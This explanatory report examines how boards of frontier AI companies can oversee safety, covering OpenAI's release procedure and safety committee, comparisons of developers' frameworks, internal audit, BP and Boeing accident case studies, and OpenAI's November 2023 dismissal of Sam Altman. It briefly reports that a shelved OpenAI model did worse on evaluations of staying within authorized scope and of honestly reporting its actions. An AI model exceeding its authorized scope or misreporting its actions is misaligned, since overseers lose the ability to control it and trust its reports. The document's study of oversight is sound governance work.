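# What Directors Need to Know to Challenge the Management of Frontier AI Companies on Safety

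## What does a frontier AI board decide, and on what information?

A board of directors is the group of people who hold final legal authority over a company. The board appoints the chief executive, approves the biggest decisions and oversees the rest, mostly through periodic meetings and the papers that come with them. Management, meaning the chief executive and the other executives, runs the company. It hires the staff, spends the money and decides what to build. Some directors also work for the company, while independent directors have no job there or other tie that might bias their judgment. Boards set up committees for detailed work, and a few AI companies have a safety committee of directors who oversee safety and security.

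Boards in every industry get most of their information from the people they supervise. This weakness is worse at a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Even the engineers who build a new model have to test it to find out what it can do. The tests are technical, and a bad decision could harm people who never used the product.

A board that worries about safety has roughly four options. It can approve or reject the company's safety framework, the published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It can also delay or stop a release, order an outside review, or replace the chief executive. Approving the framework probably matters most, because it settles in advance what counts as too dangerous, but directors have to make that judgment in the abstract, perhaps long before any model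 comes close to that threshold. Directors considering a delay have to decide quickly because the launch date is near. Dismissing a chief executive is so drastic that few directors would do it over one disputed test result.

### One release, from training to the boardroom

OpenAI has published enough of its procedure for an outsider to follow a release from start to finish. The steps below come from the April 2025 version of its main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*.

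1. Training produces a model, which is in practice a huge set of learned numbers, the model weights. Whoever copies the weights has the model. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and also AI agents for in-house use if they substantially extend what AI can do. In unclear cases an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, decides whether a model falls under the rules.
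2. Staff run evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The first round is automatic. Each test has a score, fixed beforehand, that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold: a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI has two such levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Much depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. OpenAI tests a variant that almost never refuses, with the best available tools around it, and still treats the result as a lower bound. Here management makes its first selection, since its staff choose the tests and decide how hard to push.
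3. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report, together with any observations they consider noteworthy. This is the first summary. The Safety Advisory Group reads it and concludes that the model has crossed a threshold, or that it hasn't, or that it needs a "deep dive" such as a laboratory study or probing by human experts. Scores inform that conclusion without settling it; the group makes a "holistic judgment".
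4. For a model over a threshold, a Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could come about, the protections against each, how well they work and what risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find that the safeguards don't "sufficiently minimize" the risk.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and accepts whatever risk remains. Leadership also appoints the advisory group's members and its chair, and can decide without the group.
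6. The board's Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes". It can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse the outcome.

That last step is usually a briefing. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leadership briefs the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. So a director may hear an executive summarize a panel's reading of a staff report on tests that the staff chose. Each summary is reasonable on its own, because no director can read thousands of test transcripts. But the details most likely to be lost are the ones a skeptic would want, such as a tester's disagreement, an evaluation that someone set aside as too noisy, or a week of elicitation that the schedule didn't allow. The committee is entitled to ask for all of these details, but its members have to know they exist.

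Two OpenAI decisions from September 2026 show the stakes. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, the company judged for the first time that one of its models, Astra, had reached a Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within authorized scope and one about reporting the actions it took during tasks (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

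Management can clearly stop a release based on its own account of the evidence, but the public learned of only the two results that management chose to name. A director should find out how many other evaluations were run, what they found, and whether the predecessor's scores were good.

The procedure is also changing. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The same week, the company disputed a Financial Times report that in July it had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). Either way, a director would want to know who now writes the Capabilities Reports.

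### What OpenAI's committee can do

OpenAI (2024) set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with four directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman was therefore helping to oversee decisions that were ultimately his own. Five senior technical and policy staff also sat on the committee. Its first task was to review the company's safeguards over 90 days, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman left the committee in September 2024 and its powers grew, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*. It could then, along with the full board, delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with the safety concerns.

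Until October 2025, the committee's authority rested on the board's own resolution. That month, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public mission written into its charter) controlled by the original nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object in return for commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is the signed text, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists largely the same terms.

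The committee is part of the nonprofit, and the corporation does not control it. It can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models", even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the two entities is to give the committee an "effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. On those subjects, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must give California's attorney general advance notice before it materially changes the committee's authority. Neither text lists dismissing the chief executive among the committee's powers, but the nonprofit's board can pursue this indirectly because it appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them.

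These powers are strong on paper. Not For Private Gain still considers the new structure contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose, but its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the company's first proposal.

The rights to information are more complicated. The committee's chair may attend every meeting of the corporation's board and receives whatever its directors regularly receive, plus anything further they get on safety. But the chair has no automatic right to an evaluation that isn't in the papers management prepares for that board. The committee can demand reports under the Preparedness Framework, and the nonprofit can call on the corporation's research, models and employees. If the nonprofit and the corporation disagree about what the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides. Both routes depend on a director first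 suspecting that something is missing.

It is also unclear who approves the safety framework. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that the committee would approve an integrated safety and security framework. Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, proposed changes go to the Safety Advisory Group and then to leadership for a decision. In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European law. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Material updates to it go to the committee "for oversight". The 2025 approval right may cover all of this, but a director would do well to get the answer in writing before the rewritten framework arrives.

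### How other developers compare

OpenAI's arrangements are unusual. A December 2025 study scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. The gap between the median and the combined best practices was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the best practices would have earned 75%.

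Of the twelve companies, OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored highest on board-level oversight of risk, at 90% each. Anthropic scored 25% because its board approved the framework and received the capability and safeguards reports, but the framework did not name a risk committee. The other nine scored 10% or less. The researchers concluded that in most cases the chief executive keeps substantial discretion over whether to release a model, without enough challenge from the board.

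The grades are based on documents, so a company with a thin framework may still have a vigilant board, and one with a detailed framework may not. OpenAI scored 90% because its framework lets directors review and reverse decisions, but the score is not evidence that they understand those decisions.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a newer comparison from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies. For governance and accountability, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-, while four companies failed. These grades are at best a rough guide to boards because they also cover whistleblower protection. The institute's specific criticisms are more useful. It urged OpenAI to end leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, and found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind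 could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

### Information that management doesn't edit

Companies in older industries typically have an internal audit function so that the board doesn't have to depend on management for its facts. This is a team inside the company that checks whether the company's risk management works. It is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued that AI companies should have one too.

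Schuett places internal audit in a common scheme with three "lines". The first line builds and sells the product and is responsible for the risk. The second supplies expertise and challenges the first. The third is internal audit, which takes no part in core operations. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group looks like a second line because it can challenge a launch but answers to the executives who want to launch. In the study of twelve frameworks, OpenAI was one of seven companies that scored zero on internal audit.

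Schuett expects an internal audit team to catch practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and offer whistleblowers somewhere to report concerns. Schuett also concedes that the team adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on the skill of its people. The last point seems the most serious here, because an auditor who can't judge elicitation can confirm little more than that the evaluations took place. The research linking internal audit to stronger controls and less fraud also comes from ordinary companies, where auditors know what a good control looks like.

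Boards are also gaining other possible sources of information. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, examine OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Such findings are much more useful to a board if they reach directors before management has had a chance to soften them.

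Employees can also write directly to directors. Korbak, Wang and Balesni did so in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a week after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety and alignment staff. They told the committee that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. The dismissal is contested, and this is one side's account. If they are right that staff are afraid to speak, the committee has lost a source of information that no agreement with an attorney general can replace.

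### Five competencies

More information channels won't help a director who can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Five competencies help a director make that judgment. A director who has them can think of questions like those in this table, rather than just read them out, and can notice when a reply lacks substance.

| Competency | What it is | A question it equips a director to ask |
|---|---|---|
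| Machine-learning literacy | Knowing how training and later adjustments shape a model's behavior, well enough to follow a technical argument | What changed in the model after the version you tested, and why wouldn't that change the results? |
| Reading evaluation and interpretability evidence | Judging what a test result supports, and what follows from interpretability, the research that tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings | The model scored below the threshold. How hard did the testers try to get it above? |
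| Information security | Understanding how attackers and insiders steal data, and which defenses stop them | Who could copy the weights tonight, and how soon would we notice? |
| National-security experience | Knowing from practice how states, militaries and intelligence services act | Which of our risk estimates rest on classified facts, and has anyone with clearance checked them? |
| Judgment about catastrophic risk | Weighing harms that are unlikely, enormous and perhaps irreversible | What chance of fifty deaths counts as "sufficiently minimized", and who chose that number? |

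A board can try to get the technical knowledge it needs from a single technical director, someone with research-level knowledge of machine learning or AI safety. Or it can aim for whole-board literacy, where every director understands enough of the technology to follow and question a safety argument. Both approaches are meant to support constructive challenge, which means questioning management's proposals and evidence in a way that can change the decision.

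## What did BP and Boeing show about boards without safety expertise?

Advocates of putting safety experts on company boards often cite the oil company BP and the aircraft maker Boeing. The two histories support their case, but less strongly than short accounts of them suggest. After fatal accidents, federal investigators urged BP to appoint a director who understood its most dangerous equipment, and a legal settlement required Boeing to do something similar. Both boards gained expertise, but both companies had serious accidents afterwards.

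### The Texas City explosion

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that makes ingredients for gasoline. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet high, but the control system showed about 8 feet. A backup alarm did not sound. Liquid poured over the top, through relief valves and out of an old vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. It evaporated into a cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, the explosion killed 15 contractors in and around temporary trailers and injured another 180 people.

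BP had plenty of warning. Over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups. The same vent system had been involved in eight earlier incidents, and the refinery had investigated only two as safety incidents. In 2002 BP engineers proposed connecting the stack to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option.

Texas City looked safe, though, by the measure BP watched most closely. Its recordable injury rate was a third of the industry average. That rate counts injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers a year, so it mostly reflects common accidents such as slips and falls. It is a poor measure of process safety, which means keeping flammable and toxic materials inside the pipes and tanks. A refinery can get much better at preventing falls while its pipes corrode. Because explosions are rare, several years without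 one are weak evidence that the equipment is sound.

BP's pay system reinforced the confusion. In 2003 and 2004, cost measures determined half of the Texas City refinery's bonus, and the injury rate, the only safety measure, determined a tenth. Three workers died there in 2004, and BP still raised the site's bonuses. One BP vice president told investigators that executives had considered intervening further at the refinery but held back because injury rates had improved.

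Consultants who surveyed the refinery's workforce in late 2004 found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Eight days before the explosion, the refinery's own safety plan contained a warning that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

A frontier developer could make the same mistake with refusals. The share of harmful requests that a model turns down is easy to measure and present, but it is weak evidence of whether a determined expert could get the model's help with a weapon, or whether an intruder could copy the model weights.

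### What BP's directors heard

BP had a board committee that covered safety, the Environment and Ethics Assurance Committee, but its information came up through several layers. Each refinery's annual safety report was meant for BP's chief executive but went instead to the staff of the vice president for refining, who merged it with reports from other refineries. The reports were merged further before anything reached the directors. In its 2004 risk report to the chief executive, the refining and marketing division praised "real advancements" in safety and left out that year's three major incidents and three deaths at Texas City. The reports to the board also omitted the three incidents.

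After the explosion, the Chemical Safety Board urged BP to commission an outside review. The result was the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chair, former Secretary of State James Baker. The panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people. They never met BP's board, but they read management's annual reports to the board committee for 1999 to 2005.

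Those reports gave the directors real warnings. The one for 2001 described a failure of process equipment as "a high risk issue for the company". The one for 2004 said there had been no material improvement in the widespread tolerance of people breaking basic safety rules. But the directors had no way to tell whether the remedies that management kept proposing were working.

In the 2002 report, management told the committee that it would start monitoring overdue inspections and leaks. None of the later reports discussed results for either. At Texas City, leaks rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The committee did get injury rates and a count of serious equipment-related incidents, which fell from 63 to 37 in 2003. The Baker Panel thought even that count was misleading, because such incidents are too infrequent for a year-to-year change to mean much. The report for 2005, the year of the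 explosion, still described BP's performance as in line with its improving trend, "excluding the Texas City incident".

A process-safety engineer on the board would probably have objected to the injury rates at once. But any director persistent enough to keep the previous year's papers could have noticed, without engineering training, that the promised figures on leaks and inspections had never arrived.

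The two investigations, which reported within three months of each other, agreed on most of this. In January 2007 the Baker Panel concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for good process safety, a habit it shared with other companies. It found a "substantial gulf" between how well BP's safety systems worked and how well the company thought they worked. In March the Chemical Safety Board found that the board had not provided effective oversight of major accident risks, and that no director had a background in refinery operations or process safety. (John Manzoni, who ran the refining and marketing division, did sit on the board, so the finding is best read as being about specialist knowledge.)

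The agency recommended that BP's board add a non-executive director, meaning one with no management job at BP, who had "specific professional expertise and experience in refinery operations and process safety" and would join the board's safety committee. The agency made two other recommendations to the board on the same day, which people often leave out. The directors were to make sure that employees could report incidents without fear of retaliation, and that executives used proper measures of process safety.

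The Baker Panel wanted executives and refinery staff to learn more about process safety, better indicators to reach the board, and an independent monitor to report to the directors every year for at least five years. None of its ten main recommendations called for an expert director, though the panel commended British guidance that every director should understand the main hazards and at least one should have the extra job of challenging how the company governs them.

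### Before and after Deepwater Horizon

By March 2007, BP had created a board to oversee its American operations and a system to keep the main board better informed about refinery safety, as Claims Journal (2007) reported. Later that year it hired Duane Wilson, a former ConocoPhillips refining executive who had served on the Baker Panel, as an independent monitor of its five U.S. refineries.

On April 20, 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. Managers from BP and Transocean, which owned the rig, were visiting that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work. As at Texas City five years earlier, a good injury record had coexisted with an uncontrolled hazard. The presidential commission on the spill blamed management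 failures at BP and its contractors, and observed that many of the decisions that raised the risk had also saved time and money.

In November 2010 Frank Bowman joined BP's board as a non-executive director. He had run the U.S. Navy's nuclear propulsion program and served on the Baker Panel. His safety experience was serious, but it came from reactors rather than refineries or wells.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board did not close its recommendation that BP appoint an expert director until May 2016, nine years after making it. It accepted BP's other measures in place of the appointment. The agency's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* lists several added directors with relevant backgrounds, an independent refinery expert to advise the committee, and regular reviews of process-safety indicators. The agency didn't name the directors or say when they joined, so it is hard to tell how much of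 this was in place when the well blew out. BP therefore isn't a clean test of the original recommendation, before or after 2010.

In September 2022, a vapor cloud ignited at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, and killed two employees. The cloud came from naphtha, a flammable liquid, that had been released to the ground in response to an abnormal situation, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Board Action Report* (2025). The Baker Panel had examined the same refinery in 2006 and found chronic problems with the testing of emergency shutdown systems and critical alarms. The 2022 accident shows that a fatal process accident could still happen at a BP refinery after the board had gained its experts and indicators, though it doesn't prove that the problems found in 2006 had persisted.

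### Boeing before and after the 737 MAX crashes

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia and killed all 189 people aboard. In March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed and killed 157. In both cases a flight-control program called MCAS, acting on a faulty reading from a single sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Shareholders sued Boeing's directors on the company's behalf. Under Delaware law, which governs Boeing, directors breach their duty of oversight only if they make no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system for the company's central risks, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let most of the case against the directors go ahead. According to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies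 Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), she ruled that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged both kinds of failure: the board had no mechanisms for overseeing safety before the first crash, and it ignored red flags between the first crash and the second.

No committee of Boeing's board was directly responsible for airplane safety, the board set aside no regular time for it, and management had no standing duty to report on it. After the Lion Air crash, the directors decided to put off their own investigation.

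The judge was deciding, before any trial, whether the shareholders could go on with the suit, and at that stage a court assumes that well-pleaded allegations are true. Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* noted that the claims against Boeing's officers were dismissed. The court also relied on what was missing from the board's documents. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) quoted the court as finding it fair to infer that "exculpatory information not reflected in the document production does not exist", so directors who had discussed safety but kept no record would have looked just as bad.

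The court's complaint was about reporting and attention, and only indirectly about expertise. Boeing's board had a fair amount of aviation experience before the crashes. David Calhoun had run General Electric's aircraft-engine business, Lawrence Kellner had run Continental Airlines, and the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, was an aerospace engineer. None of them was mainly a safety specialist, but they could surely have followed an explanation of MCAS if someone had given them one.

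The settlement, which the court approved in February 2022, nevertheless required Boeing to add, within a year, a director with experience in aviation or aerospace, engineering, or product-safety oversight, and to keep at least three such directors. Calhoun and Kellner would probably have met this broad definition in 2018. The settlement also provided for an ombudsperson to hear concerns from the Boeing employees who do certification work on the government's behalf, which seems closer to what the court had found lacking.

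By then Boeing had already rebuilt its safety oversight. In August 2019 the board created an Aerospace Safety Committee to oversee the design, manufacture and maintenance of the company's products. It also recruited John Richardson, another former head of the Navy's nuclear propulsion program; David Joyce, who had run GE's aviation business; and Stayce Harris, a former airline pilot and Air Force inspector general. On paper, the board seemed about as well qualified as it could be.

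On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after takeoff. Nobody died. Federal investigators found that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed them to allow a repair, and nobody had recorded the removal.

Seven weeks later, an expert panel that the Federal Aviation Administration had convened on Congress's orders published its review of Boeing's safety culture. The panel had started work in early 2023, before the blowout. It found a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the company on safety. Boeing had the committee and the experts by then, but employees still doubted that they could report problems without retaliation, and many didn't understand the company's new safety procedures.

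### Expertise, information, committees and money

At least four things could explain these failures. The table sets them against the four best-documented accidents.

| | BP, Texas City (2005) | BP, Deepwater Horizon (2010) | Boeing, MAX crashes (2018–19) | Boeing, panel blowout (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee covering safety | Yes | Yes | None for airplane safety | Yes |
| Expertise available to the board | Oil executives, no process-safety specialist | A refinery monitor; other additions hard to date | Aviation executives, no safety specialist | Aviation and nuclear-safety experience |
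| Safety information | Warnings arrived, but diluted and without key measures | Better on refineries; unclear on drilling | No regular reporting to the board | Employees doubted they could report problems safely |
| Cost or schedule pressure | Strong, though investigators differed on its role | Many risky decisions saved time and money | Central to the shareholders' case | Less clear |

Having a committee was not enough, since one existed before three of the four accidents. Expertise varied too much across the four cases to explain the accidents on its own. Poor information is the most consistent problem, although the 2024 evidence concerns employees and managers, and it is less clear what directors heard.

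The Chemical Safety Board listed budget cuts among the root causes of the Texas City explosion, but the Baker Panel couldn't establish whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety money to save costs. BP sought budget cuts of 25% at the refinery in 1999 and again in 2005, after a year in which the site had made over $1 billion in profit. The refinery's head argued that the second cut was too deep and got less than half of it restored. If the Chemical Safety Board is right, an expert director could have explained what the cuts would do to the equipment, but would still have needed other directors' votes to reverse them.

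Other people also had technical knowledge, but it didn't help much. In August 2004 the refinery's process-safety manager showed colleagues that Texas City accounted for over 90% of BP's refining losses from process accidents that year. In September, BP's refining leaders heard at a meeting that the refinery was high-risk. The federal workplace-safety regulator made the same mistake as BP by concentrating on sites with high injury rates, though it had promised to look harder at catastrophic risks after a 1989 explosion at another Texas plant killed 23 people. It had carried out only one planned process-safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998.

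The case for an expert director therefore has to rest on the board's power to demand a missing figure and refuse to approve a budget until it arrives. That seems plausible, because the people at BP who understood process safety lacked this power, while those who had it were looking at injury rates. Boeing's experience after 2019 suggests that the expert also needs a way to hear from people on the factory floor.

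The expertise also has to match the hazard. BP's monitor knew refineries, but the company's next disaster was at a well. A frontier developer that recruits a biosecurity specialist after a pathogen scare could be just as exposed to a cyberattack, or to an AI agent that its staff can't control.

The later accidents don't show that the experts were useless. Nobody knows how many accidents they prevented, and a few new directors can't quickly change maintenance or factory habits that took decades to form. The original disasters are also weak evidence that boards need safety experts, because many companies without one on the board have never had an explosion, and investigators don't write reports about those companies. Studies that compare many boards are a better guide to what an expert adds on average. BP and Boeing are more useful for showing how a board can have a committee, regular papers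 and an improving safety figure while the main hazard gets worse.

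## What did OpenAI's November 2023 crisis show about board expertise?

Unlike BP's directors, who kept trusting management as warnings accumulated, OpenAI's directors decided in November 2023 that they couldn't trust their chief executive, Sam Altman, and dismissed him. Five days later he was back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. The board knew a good deal about AI, although early coverage made the directors who dismissed Altman look like "clumsy amateurs", as Fortune (2024) put it. Half the board's members worked at OpenAI, and one was among the world's best-known machine-learning researchers.

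| Director | Background | What happened in November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive; earlier ran the startup incubator Y Combinator | Lost his job and board seat; returned as chief executive |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI's president and board chair; earlier chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe | Lost his board seat and quit; returned as president |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI's chief scientist; co-creator of AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition system | Voted for removal, changed sides, left the board |
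| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora | Voted for removal; stayed on the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur and AI educator | Voted for removal; left the board |
| Helen Toner | Strategy director at a Georgetown University research center, working mainly on catastrophic risks from AI | Voted for removal; left the board |

### The removal and the return

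Three other directors had left earlier in 2023, so four votes were a majority. Sutskever had been thinking about replacing Altman for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, his sworn testimony from October 2025, he waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". In fall 2023 he took his concerns to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, who asked him for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

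On November 16 the four directors signed Altman's dismissal. They told him by video call the next day and announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Murati became interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow. On November 19 the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. By the next day more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, including Murati, who signed first, and Sutskever. Altman then returned, with a new board of D'Angelo, the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers.

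### Was the board too inexperienced?

Sutskever's deposition is the critics' best evidence. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". His memo suggested several people the directors might want to talk to, but he spoke to none of those the lawyers asked him about, and he recalled no discussion with other directors about doing so. Asked why not, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He also hadn't expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way.

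Murati also faulted the process, even though she had supplied much of the evidence. Toner complained that Murati had been "remarkably passive" after the dismissal and never told her team how much her reports had influenced it. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, quotes Toner saying that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Whether or not that is fair, the directors had made Murati interim chief executive without settling what she would say in public, which a more experienced board would probably have done before the vote.

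The board's size made this worse. Four people had to investigate the chief executive, plan a succession and prepare for the reaction of employees and Microsoft. The chair, Brockman, couldn't run the process because he was one of the two people they were discussing.

The directors had reason to move quickly and in secret. Sutskever thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear", and every interview with an executive risked tipping Altman off. Still, they could have hired a law firm to investigate in confidence, which is roughly what their successors did after the crisis. None of this shows whether the directors were right about Altman, since a board can have good grounds for a dismissal and still handle it badly.

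### Did management mislead the board?

On a podcast in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. By her account, OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without warning the board, and Altman presented himself as having no financial interest in the company without telling the directors that he owned its startup fund. She said he gave them inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes "on multiple occasions". She also accused him of lying to other directors to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that, according to Fortune (2024), treated Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's.

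At the 2026 trial, Altman answered that it had all been miscommunication and a breakdown of trust. He called his removal an "incredible betrayal" and said the board had given him little justification, according to Quartz (2026). Another director, Sutskever, shared Altman's unhappiness about Toner's paper. He considered it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member to publish, and at one point supported removing her.

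OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to review what had happened. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings, parts of which support each side. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its authority and that its public statement had "accurately recounted" its reasons. But it also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". WilmerHale attributed the decision to a loss of trust and found that it "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security".

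That last finding mostly doesn't rebut Toner, although OpenAI's new directors later used it that way. Toner's main charge was that Altman had misinformed the board, partly about safety procedures. A director could believe that every OpenAI product was safe and still dismiss a chief executive for misdescribing how the company checked them. Murati's criticisms fit this reading, since she called them "completely management related".

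Fortune (2024) noted that the summary never explained what had caused the loss of trust, so outsiders can't tell whether WilmerHale examined Toner's specific accusations and rejected them, or accepted some and judged them too minor to require dismissal. Toner and McCauley clearly thought the outcome too lenient. "Deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable," they said in a statement quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

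### What the trial added

In the spring of 2026, a federal jury in Oakland heard Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and OpenAI, which Musk co-founded, of betraying the company's charitable mission. Most of the main figures in the November 2023 crisis testified. On May 18 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never had to decide who had told the truth about the firing.

The testimony is still the best public evidence, though several witnesses had something at stake. Shivon Zilis, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2020 to 2023, has four children with Musk. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

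The trial strengthened Toner's account of the ChatGPT launch. She testified that she had learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. Zilis said the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern about a launch "without any semblance of board communication", as Robertson, Lopatto and Field reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (2026). She must have meant the directors who didn't work at OpenAI, since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also on the board and surely knew about the launch. McCauley, a director since 2018, supported the broader complaint, saying "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra.

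The evidence about GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, is much messier. The dispute concerns the Deployment Safety Board, a panel separate from the board of directors that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review risky models before release. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*, Toner testified that GPT-4 Turbo came out without the panel's review and that Altman had told the directors it didn't need one. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had exempted a new model, apparently the same one. But AI Directory reported that she sent the model to the panel anyway. If so, either Toner was wrong that there was no review, or Murati's referral never led to one.

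Sutskever's memo had cited the episode as an example of Altman's lying, but he had heard about it only from Murati and never asked Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion was in question. Under oath, he said he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the panel, or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. "But back then, I thought I knew it."

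### What would have exposed each safety claim?

Three episodes concern safety reviews specifically, and different skills would have helped with each.

In late 2022, Altman allegedly told the board that a safety panel had approved several features of a forthcoming model. Toner asked for the paperwork. She found that the most controversial features had not been approved, according to the reporter Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker and whose account is reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. Toner could therefore check Altman's claim by requesting documents. She perhaps needed some technical understanding to know which features mattered, but she didn't need to evaluate them herself.

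Microsoft's early release of a version of GPT-4 was harder to catch. Toner testified that Microsoft released it without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. The release, in India, was one of the red flags that led to Altman's removal, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. The problem was an omission, so the directors had no statement to check and no obvious document to request. Direct access to the staff who ran the reviews would have been the quickest way to find out. Without that access, the board could have required a regular list of every release, including Microsoft's, with the date of each approval.

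For GPT-4 Turbo, the directors could probably have established what the legal advice was and whether a review took place by calling Kwon and asking for the panel's record. Machine-learning knowledge would have helped with the narrower question of whether GPT-4 Turbo differed enough from the original GPT-4 to need a fresh review. Sutskever was better placed than almost anyone to answer that, but his expertise didn't prompt him to check what Murati had told him.

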